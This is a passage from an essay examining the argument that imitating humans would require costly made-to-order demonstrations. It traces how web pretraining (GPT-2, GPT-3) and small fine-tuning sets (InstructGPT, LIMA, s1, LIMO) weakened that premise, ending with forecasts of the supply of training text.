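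Some commentary on AI safety contains arguments that may resemble this objection. Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar could not tell from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one that could beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitation requires all the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. By the same reasoning, an exact imitation of a person would require an extremely powerful AI, and people might be able to build dangerous systems well before they could build that one.

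These arguments are about how powerful the imitator has to be, and they would hold even if the data were free. Eli, a reader who posted notes on the commentary, also took Yudkowsky to mean that exact imitations would need enormous computing power. The commentary comes closest to discussing the cost of examples in the remark, mentioned earlier, about month-long examples.

Christiano replied that his approach did not rely on perfect imitation. So even if the missing challenges were about data, his scheme did not have to be accurate enough to meet them. Dai's claim was about a lower standard, that imitations be as safe as real people, and its strength depends on how accurate an imitation must be to meet that standard. Cohen thought moderate errors about human values would do little harm, since modelling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be a very large error. Six years later,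 Cohen and Hutter (2025) were still answering arguments to the contrary in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

### What the writers argued and what they assumed

Nearly all the arguments in these texts concern premise 4. Christiano, Taylor and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Dai all gave reasons why copying a person might be harder than building a capable system in some other way. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Dai added that human imitations could be faster and cheaper than people but not smarter, so they would lose out to other kinds of AI. Only Dai's argument about crude learning methods makes the comparison depend on how much data about people is available, and Cohen had a good answer to it.

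Premise 1, that the examples must cover most of what people do, came up when Dai asked how an imitation would talk about its childhood if the recordings contained no such conversations. Cohen had said that the recordings could include the tasks one cared about, or tasks close enough for the system to generalise from. When asked what kind of computation would let the imitation invent plausible memories, Cohen said he didn't know. Neither offered evidence about how close the tasks had to be.

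On premise 3, the price, Dai wrote that the data would be expensive but did not estimate how expensive. Cohen mentioned that having to employ the household was an extra burden on his scheme, and said this burden would have fallen by the time the system was doing useful work. As a rough estimate, a household with somebody at the computer 16 hours a day would cost about $175,000 a year in wages at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. Typing 40 words a minute for half that time, it would produce about 7 million words a year. A thousand households would produce 7 billion words a year for $175 million, which a large technology company could have afforded in 2019 but a research group could not. Nobody in the discussion estimated how many words would be enough.

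Premise 2, that people must make the examples to order, was assumed throughout. Cohen's households would have worked specially for the purpose, and Taylor and colleagues' corpus had to come from one particular person. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website that also came up in the thread, goes further and raises the idea of recording people's brains while they look at images, then training a network to match the activity. But it suggests that a model trained on data from enough people could adapt quickly to new ones.

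The assumption had some basis, because these writers wanted to copy people they had reason to trust, and to know what those people were looking at when they acted. Text that strangers published for their own purposes doesn't provide grounds for that trust or a record of what the strangers were looking at.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from the web, in February 2019, some months before Cohen and Dai's exchange. Neither mentioned it or any other use of web text. Dai referred to language modelling once, in a list of fields where messy methods were beating careful designs. Cohen came closer to what followed by supposing that a predictor could learn any amount about the world before it learned about people in particular. He also suggested giving the household a second computer, with a prediction program "trained on other things", but did not say what things.

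## Web text as a supply of demonstrations, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), began with the problem at the centre of the demonstration-cost objection, although it was about language software, not safety. It described the usual way to build a machine learning system: collect examples of correct behaviour on one task, then train the system to imitate them. Radford, Wu and colleagues thought this produced narrow experts that failed easily on unfamiliar inputs. They wanted a system that could do many tasks, eventually without anyone having to assemble a set of examples for each.

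One way to build a system that could cope with new tasks was to train it on many tasks at once. The two most ambitious attempts up to then had used 10 and 17 sets of examples. Radford and colleagues pointed out that for such a system, each set counts as a single example of a task. Machine learning systems then needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so this approach might need hundreds or thousands of sets. The group thought it would be "very difficult to continue to scale" the creation of datasets that far. CoQA, a reading test they used, had more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs collected by hand, so a thousand sets of that size would contain more than 127 million.

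They accepted that a general system needs a broad range of examples and that people could hardly write enough of them to order, so they used examples that people had already written.

### Tasks written as text

To learn one task, such as translating English into French, a system has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given the English one. A system that does several tasks could translate, summarise or reply to the same sentence, so it has to estimate p(output | input, task), the probability of each output given both the input and the task the user wants done.

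Engineers had often built the choice of task into a system's design, for instance by giving each task its own component. But ordinary language can express the task as well as the input and the output. Radford and colleagues took this idea from McCann and colleagues, who had trained one system on many tasks in this form in 2018. Each example is a single string. A translation example has an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English text and the French version, and a reading exercise has an instruction to answer the question, followed by a document, a question and an answer.

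A language model learns to predict every token of such a string from the tokens before it. Its loss on the string is the sum of three parts:

−log p(task, input, output) = −log p(task) − log p(input | task) − log p(output | input, task)

An engineer training a translation system would minimise only the last part. The language model also has to predict the instruction and the English text, but if it predicts every part as well as possible, it predicts the French as well as possible, so nobody has to mark which part is the output.

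Real training never reaches that ideal. A model of limited size may reduce its total loss faster by improving at English than at French. Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy". In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

Web pages are also far messier than these strings, but the GPT-2 team speculated that a large enough model would still learn the tasks people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because doing so would help it predict what comes next. They found translations in passing on English pages, including one that quotes a man called Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" The words "in French" state the task, "perfume" is the input and "parfum" is the output. If "parfum" were a single token, it would add 10.8 to the loss of a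 model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but only 0.7 to the loss of a model that gave it a probability of one half. Training therefore favours whatever helps the model translate the word, even though the writer was only reporting Burr's opinion of it.

Nobody checks such demonstrations, and another of the team's examples, "As-tu aller au cinéma?", isn't correct French. But the web contains many tasks that people do once, in passing, so it is a broader source than the routine translations and captions "in the wild" that Halevy and colleagues had recommended in 2009.

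The team wanted text from as many subjects and settings as possible. The large public collections of web pages contained a lot of unintelligible text, and paying people to sort through it would have been extremely expensive. So the team took only pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had shared through links that earned at least three points from other users' votes. People had written the pages, shared the links and voted on them for their own reasons, and the team thanked them in the paper's acknowledgements. After cleaning, the team had 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. At about six bytes a word, that is nearly 7 billion words, roughly what the thousand households imagined in the previous section would type in a year.

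### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team tested it on standard tasks without training it further on any of them.

On CoQA, GPT-2 read a passage and a conversation about it, then answered the next question. It got an F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, of 55 out of 100. People score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, all of which had trained on CoQA's 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. It often relied on crude rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. About 15% of the passages from news articles were in its training text, and the team estimated that this raised its overall score by at most one point. The questions and answers could not have been in the training text, because CoQA came out after the team's cut-off date for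 links.

GPT-2 scored 11.5 in translating French to English on BLEU, which rates a translation out of 100 by how many of its short runs of words also appear in a human translation. The best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The 11.5 still surprised its developers, who had filtered out non-English pages. A language detector found just 10 megabytes of French in the training text, about one five-hundredth of what researchers usually gave systems trained without translated pairs.

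To get summaries from GPT-2, the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article. People online often write this abbreviation, short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary. On a measure of overlap with human summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.4, barely above three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0) and far below the first three sentences (31.6). It confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. Without "TL;DR:" it scored only 15.0, so the model had learned that a summary should follow the abbreviation, even though it could not yet summarize well.

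Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes this performance was "still far from use-able". Given these numbers, a reader in 2019 could reasonably have doubted that free examples from the web would replace paid demonstrations.

GPT-3 made that doubt harder to maintain. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the same reason for the work as the GPT-2 team had. By then, the standard method was to pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands per task. Such sets were hard to collect for many useful tasks, from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and each new task needed its own set.

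GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). The examples came before the question in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters.

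| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge (% correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

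GPT-2's prompts for translation and factual questions included examples, so the few-shot column is the closest comparison in those rows. The last column gives the best results that Brown and colleagues listed in 2020, though they suspected that the 35.0 for French to English was not the best available. They reported no summarisation test.

GPT-3 also had much more non-English text to learn from, which made up 7% of the words in its training data. But smaller versions trained on the same data translated less well, so size mattered too. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples for each of eight tasks, 256 in all. BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0. The best fine-tuned system reached 89.0.

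But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, with 49.4% of its answers correct. Brown and colleagues noticed that it was generally weak at comparing pairs of sentences. This may be partly because people seldom have a reason to write out such comparisons. A programming error had also left some test material in the training data. The team judged that this made little difference to most scores, but they could not afford the computing, now their main expense, to retrain the model and make sure.

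### Taking the translations out

These scores fit Radford and colleagues' account of how the models learned, but they don't rule out other explanations. A model might learn English and French separately and then work out how they correspond, as the systems trained without translated pairs had done. To test the account, researchers had to look for demonstrations in the training text and check how models performed without them.

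Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. No translations had been deliberately added to that text. They used software to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then matched up sentences with nearly the same meaning. Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated sentence, but the training text was large enough to yield more than 30 million pairs.

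These accidental translations were good training data. When Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs, it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection.

They then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, replacing those passages with other text in two languages to keep the total the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Italian and Spanish.

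| Model | Examples in the prompt | With translations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The removed passages made up only 0.5% of the training data, yet the smaller model lost about half its score without them. The larger model lost much less. It may have made better use of weaker clues, such as words that European languages share, and of translations the software had missed. Briakou and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment at PaLM's full size, so it is unknown how much the 30 million pairs helped the 540-billion-parameter model.

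They did find that the full model was sensitive to how web writers label a translation. Researchers usually put "French:" before the space for the answer, but many translations in the training text followed a label in the language itself, such as "Français:". When the prompt used these native-language labels and included no examples, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because it replied in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference. One would expect these results if the model had learned p(output | input, task) from web pages, with the label or the examples specifying the task.

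A more tightly controlled experiment gave a similar result for small models. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch. Removing every document that mixed two languages, about 2% of the total, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, around 0.3% of the total, raised it to 20.2. Putting back only the documents that mixed languages without translating, which were five times as common, raised it to just 12.4.

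Many of the useful documents were dictionary pages, Airbnb listings and theses with abstracts in two languages. People wrote them for readers or guests, not to train a machine. A model trained without any mixed-language documents produced German only 44% of the time when asked to translate English into German, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Its German often left out details, such as the word "immediately". Yet scores on tests of reasoning and common sense hardly changed in any of the languages. Shao and colleagues studied only European languages in the Latin alphabet, and larger models might depend less on the translations.

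GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt is more puzzling, because web pages rarely contain neat lists of worked examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, argued that ordinary prose contains a looser equivalent, pairs of phrases with similar structure. An article might mention mortality rates "again in 2015" and, some sentences later, infant mortality "in 2013", so the earlier phrase helps a reader guess how the later one will end. The researchers identified such pairs by training a model briefly on the earlier phrase and checking whether it then predicted the later one better.

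They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. Accuracy on small tasks with examples in the prompt, such as putting verbs into the past tense, fell by 51%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by 2%. The 51% drop probably overstates what the models would lose if the patterns were merely absent, because the models learned from the altered text that patterns break off. Still, the result suggests that writers had been unknowingly demonstrating how to continue a pattern.

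### Documents that show a procedure

Translation is a good example of web text supplying demonstrations, because a page can contain a sentence together with its translation. But most arithmetic problems a user might pose have never appeared anywhere with their answers, so the model has to learn the method for solving them.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for documents that teach methods. They gave two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. Then they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to each answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would have been impossible, so they used an approximation:

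influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's loss on the document and f is the log-probability of the answer. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the model's parameters would shift if the document had counted slightly more in training, where H measures how sharply each shift would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by ∇f gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

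The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to some of the steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly instead. For a question about the slope of a line between two points, one such document was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

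The 5 million documents were a sample of the training text and may not have included the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely but said that work of this kind provides "evidence, and not proof". *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reached a compatible conclusion by comparing models' answers with how often related phrases occur together in their training text. As models grew, they relied more on memorised text for factual questions, but their translations and reasoning became more original.

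Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, controlled exactly which methods appeared in their models' training data. They trained small models, with up to 152 million parameters, on a mixture of web text and computer-generated arithmetic. The arithmetic included multiplying and then adding, but never the reverse. The main model still solved all 200 test problems that required adding and then multiplying, while models trained only on the web text solved none.

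Lee and colleagues then took the main model when it could solve 17 of the problems and continued its training without the worked examples. It ended up solving none, compared with 148 when they instead removed the same amount of material at random. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the method. In a separate comparison of models with 86 million parameters, each briefly trained on arithmetic, the one first trained on computer code solved 130 problems, while the one first trained on web text solved 26. Ruis and colleagues had also found that code was unusually influential for mathematics.

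Their work also gives a reason to be cautious about tracing an ability to particular documents. When Lee and colleagues ranked the same pieces of text by influence in training runs with different random starting points or settings, the rankings had almost nothing in common. Only the patterns for whole categories, such as worked examples, were consistent across runs. Ruis and colleagues used another method on far larger models, but their claims about kinds of document are probably safer than their claims about any single one. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding the source of a model's knowledge in its training data as "an open research question".

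### The premise that failed

Premise 2 of the objection, that people must make the examples to order, turned out to be false for a great many written tasks. The students who translated their abstracts and the programmer who published a function for slopes had already produced examples. Premise 3, about how the price of examples grows, also fails for those tasks, whatever it would have cost to commission the text. The availability of web text also weakens Dai's argument that crude learning methods waste data about people. GPT-3's training was crude and used an enormous amount of such data, but nobody paid wages for it.

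These experiments are largely consistent with premise 1, that a general system needs examples covering most of what people do. Radford and colleagues deliberately looked for variety, and small models trained without one narrow kind of document lost much of one particular skill. But the examples do not have to cover every case. Lee and colleagues' model handled an order of operations it had never seen, and Shao and colleagues' models kept most of their ability to answer questions across languages without any mixed documents. The robotics evidence left open whether skill at one task carries over to another, and the answer seems to depend on the tasks. Models trained without translated text could still reason in German, but they lost the ability to translate into it.

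Web text also covers some work that leaves no record of its own, such as an electrician's search for a fault, because electricians explain on forums how they do it. A model can learn from these explanations, but they include only the part of the method that people can put into words.

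## How few made-to-order demonstrations were needed after pretraining, 2022 to 2026

A model pretrained on web text may be able to do a task and still not do it when asked, because it has learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three instructions to write other stories. This is a reasonable prediction, since writing prompts on web pages often appear in lists.

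One way to describe the problem is to split the model's output into kinds of continuation, k:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(k | prompt) × p(output | prompt, k)

The first factor is how likely the model is to attempt each kind of continuation, and the second is what it writes if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for a story has a 10% chance of writing one and a 60% chance of listing more prompts. Fine-tuning on examples in which a story follows the request might raise the 10% to 99% without making the stories any better. That could take few examples, because picking one kind of continuation out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of information.

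### InstructGPT

The first large test was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, fine-tuned at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied 12,725 demonstrations for training by answering 1,430 prompts from customers and 11,295 of their own. The team made some of the contractors' prompts by combining one instruction with different sets of sample answers. The contractors' answers averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for the customers'. Together they came to roughly 550,000 tokens, or one for every 540,000 tokens of GPT-3's pretraining.

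The contractors also ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A second model learned to predict these rankings, much as Christiano had suggested in his essay on feedback. Its predictions served as the score for reinforcement learning on another 31,144 prompts.

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples chosen to make it follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone did better than careful prompting, and training on feedback then improved the answers further.

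Fine-tuning the largest model on the demonstrations took 0.13% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took 1.6%.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than the version trained on the contractors' demonstrations. The public collections were weighted towards tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and answering questions, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

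The InstructGPT team noticed that the model could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned code. They thought this mattered because it is "prohibitively expensive to have humans supervise models on every task they perform". That is nearly the objection about the cost of demonstrations, and the team's answer was that a model might learn to follow instructions in general. Their evidence was a few hand-picked cases, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It also handled some kinds of request badly, including questions that contained a false assumption. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The team suspected that too few of the training prompts were of this kind.

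### From thousands of examples to hundreds

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from only 175 human demonstrations, which they and their labmates wrote. Each consisted of an instruction and one worked example. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write new ones, then write inputs and answers for them. A program discarded near-duplicates and obvious failures. This left 82,439 worked examples, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself.

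They tested the result on 119 language tasks, scoring each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on a research collection of tasks in the same style as the test, so human examples were still useful.

The improvement probably did not come from new knowledge, because GPT-3 had written the answers it was learning from. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found only 54% valid in every respect. But the examples consistently showed an instruction followed by an answer, a pattern GPT-3 had seldom produced before.

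The 175 tasks also illustrate Christiano's point that written answers, unlike scores, can train any number of later systems. Three years later, *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same tasks to fine-tune three newer models.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used carefully selected examples instead of machine-written ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 examples without any feedback. Of these, 750 were already on the web: 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. Another 50 came from a research collection. The researchers wrote only the remaining 200 answers themselves.

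Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. The commercial systems differed from LIMA in many ways besides their fine-tuning examples, so a fairer comparison is with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples from a project called Alpaca. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA to that model.

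LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, but the model could still hold one. Adding 30 conversations greatly improved this ability. Thirteen examples of how to handle harmful requests were less effective, and the model still gave unsafe answers to four of ten malicious prompts.

### A thousand worked solutions

Competition mathematics takes more than learning a format, which may be most of what following instructions requires. Two experiments in 2025 still obtained large gains in mathematics from about a thousand examples. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students.

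For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied. Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions. The automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them correct, but the researchers accepted this because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the number of problems the model solved from 8 to 15. The number rose to 17 when a program inserted the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 44.6%, or about 13 problems.

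*It's Not That Simple* (2025), a later critique, found that s1's scores rose with the length of its reasoning mainly because cutting answers short lowered the scores, and that models showed this pattern with or without the 1,000 examples. But it accepted that the fine-tuned model reasoned well.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems, with solutions from both people and models. The score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The team averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, so its figures are not directly comparable with s1's. The same model reached 50.2% after training on 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. After training on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection, it scored 6.5%, worse than with no extra training. Ye and colleagues blamed poorly chosen solutions.

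People wrote none of s1's solutions and only some of LIMO's, but these small numbers leave out a lot of earlier work. Alibaba had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The teacher models had to learn to reason before they could write solutions, which DeepSeek-R1 did through reinforcement learning on millions of samples. The LIMO team also filtered tens of millions of problems, using several models to remove the easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from their pool solved only 11 problems.

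### Whether fine-tuning only selects abilities

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. In the formula above, fine-tuning would change p(k | prompt) but barely change p(output | prompt, k). Muennighoff and colleagues extended the idea to mathematics, suggesting that their examples "just" activated an ability to reason that the model already had.

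If so, the same examples should do less for a model with weaker pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design with poorer mathematical training data, on the 817 LIMO examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. On MATH500, an easier test, it scored 60.4% and the newer model scored 94.8%. This is strong evidence that the examples weren't enough by themselves, but pretraining may not account for the whole gap, since Alibaba had also fine-tuned the two models differently.

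The way LIMA was tested is more open to doubt. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two small LLaMA models on tens of thousands of answers that ChatGPT had given to users. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before, and sometimes worse. One of them answered a question about machine learning with an overview and a list of differences, as ChatGPT did, but got everything wrong. The crowd workers had noticed the style but not the errors. LIMA's scores also came from crowd workers' preferences, so they may reflect its style more than its knowledge.

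These results fit the hypothesis rather well, though they are discouraging for anyone hoping to match a strong system by fine-tuning a weak one. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers hardly helped, whereas starting with a larger pretrained model did. Another of the paper's experiments is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one test of factual knowledge. Training on these significantly improved LLaMA's accuracy on that test, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The examples may have taught LLaMA only how to retrieve facts it already had in the form the test required. But they may have taught it new facts, in which case fine-tuning does more than select from what a model learned in pretraining.

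Evidence that more examples keep helping also counts against the hypothesis. A model fine-tuned on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72.6% on the AIME, far above s1. The number of examples may not explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 was also a better teacher, scoring 79.8% to the 60.0% of s1's teacher, Gemini. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept the teacher the same and trained on their whole pool of 59,000 examples, the model solved 16 problems instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. They left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match 800,000.

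Later papers disagree partly because the hypothesis is vague. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed stylistic words, and others in which forcing new knowledge into a model through fine-tuning made it hallucinate more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the earlier successes showed only that light methods work to some degree and did not measure how much of what fine-tuning teaches is superficial.

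*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis have appealed to three different things: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters must change, and how much a good prompt can achieve without any training. Critics reply that on many tasks a model keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This definition could measure prompts, sets of examples and parameter changes on one scale.

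A few hundred or a few thousand examples were enough to make pretrained models useful for a wide range of tasks. That answers the objection about the cost of demonstrations, even if fine-tuning does teach some new abilities.

### Examples per task

Pretraining changed the cost formula's number of examples per task, which the first illustration set at 1,000. The table estimates the cost of the answers that people wrote specially for these projects, using the same illustration's half an hour per example and $30 an hour.

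| Project | Fine-tuning examples | Answers people wrote for it | Cost at the assumed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, demonstrations only | 12,725 | at most 12,725 | at most $191,000 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 175 | $2,600 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 200 | $3,000 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| LIMO | 817 | at most 817 | at most $12,300 |

If each ranking took ten minutes, InstructGPT's feedback would add about $166,000, so the rankings may have cost about as much as the demonstrations. LIMA had about a sixty-fourth as many specially written answers as InstructGPT, but they were longer, averaging 334 tokens, so the amount of writing fell only to about an eighth.

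The number of demonstrations no longer grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which matters more than any of the totals. Nobody wrote an example for most of the things people asked these models to do. If a task is common in the pretraining text, it can need almost no new demonstrations, and premise 3, about how the price grows, fails for that task.

A small number of demonstrations may not be enough for rarer tasks. Wang and colleagues warned that their method might mostly improve performance on tasks that appear often in pretraining text and be brittle on unusual ones. Gudibande and colleagues thought that making a weak pretrained model broadly match ChatGPT would take an extremely large and varied set of examples, much closer in size to the pretraining data.

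## The supply and price of new human text, 2022 to 2026

A few hundred demonstrations were enough for fine-tuning only because pretraining had already supplied trillions of words written by other people. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. Larger training runs have usually needed more text as well as more computing power. If that continues, developers will at some point need more text than people have published, and they would have to pay people to write the rest. The demonstration-cost objection rested on the assumption that they would have to do this from the start.

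### Estimates of the stock

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its first forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), compared the amount of text in existence with the amount developers were using. Ordinary internet users write most of this text, so the researchers modelled its growth from the world's population and the share of people online, assuming that each user writes a constant amount. They made five estimates of the stock, including one based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another based on all the speech that people might record. The combined range was 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. They trusted the upper end least, since even 10 quadrillion words would take a worldwide effort to record phone calls, text messages and video meetings.

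Developers preferred text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, an editor's approval or, for GPT-2's web pages, readers' votes. Villalobos and colleagues counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality training set, and estimated that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text existed. The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been doubling in size every 16 months. At that rate, the largest would reach 9 trillion words in just under three years, so they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

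The first of these limits did not hold. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than the central estimate of 9 trillion. By then Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl alone contained about 36 trillion high-quality words.

In their revised forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, the pages indexed by search engines 510 trillion, and the whole web 3,100 trillion. Most of the text that search engines can't reach is in social media posts and private messages. Using it would violate people's privacy, and several companies control it. Even using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. The researchers therefore focused on the indexed web. After excluding text too poor to train on and allowing for repeated use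 of the rest, they estimated an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

| | 2022 forecast, high-quality text | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock | 9 trillion words (12 trillion tokens) | 300 trillion tokens |
| Largest known training set | 2 trillion words (2.7 trillion tokens) | 15 trillion tokens |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
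| When training sets match the stock | probably before 2026 | between 2026 and 2032 |

The 2024 forecast gave equal weight to two projections of demand. One continued the historical trend, and the other started from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a rule of thumb from DeepMind is that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. A training run of C operations should therefore use

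D = √(20C / 6)

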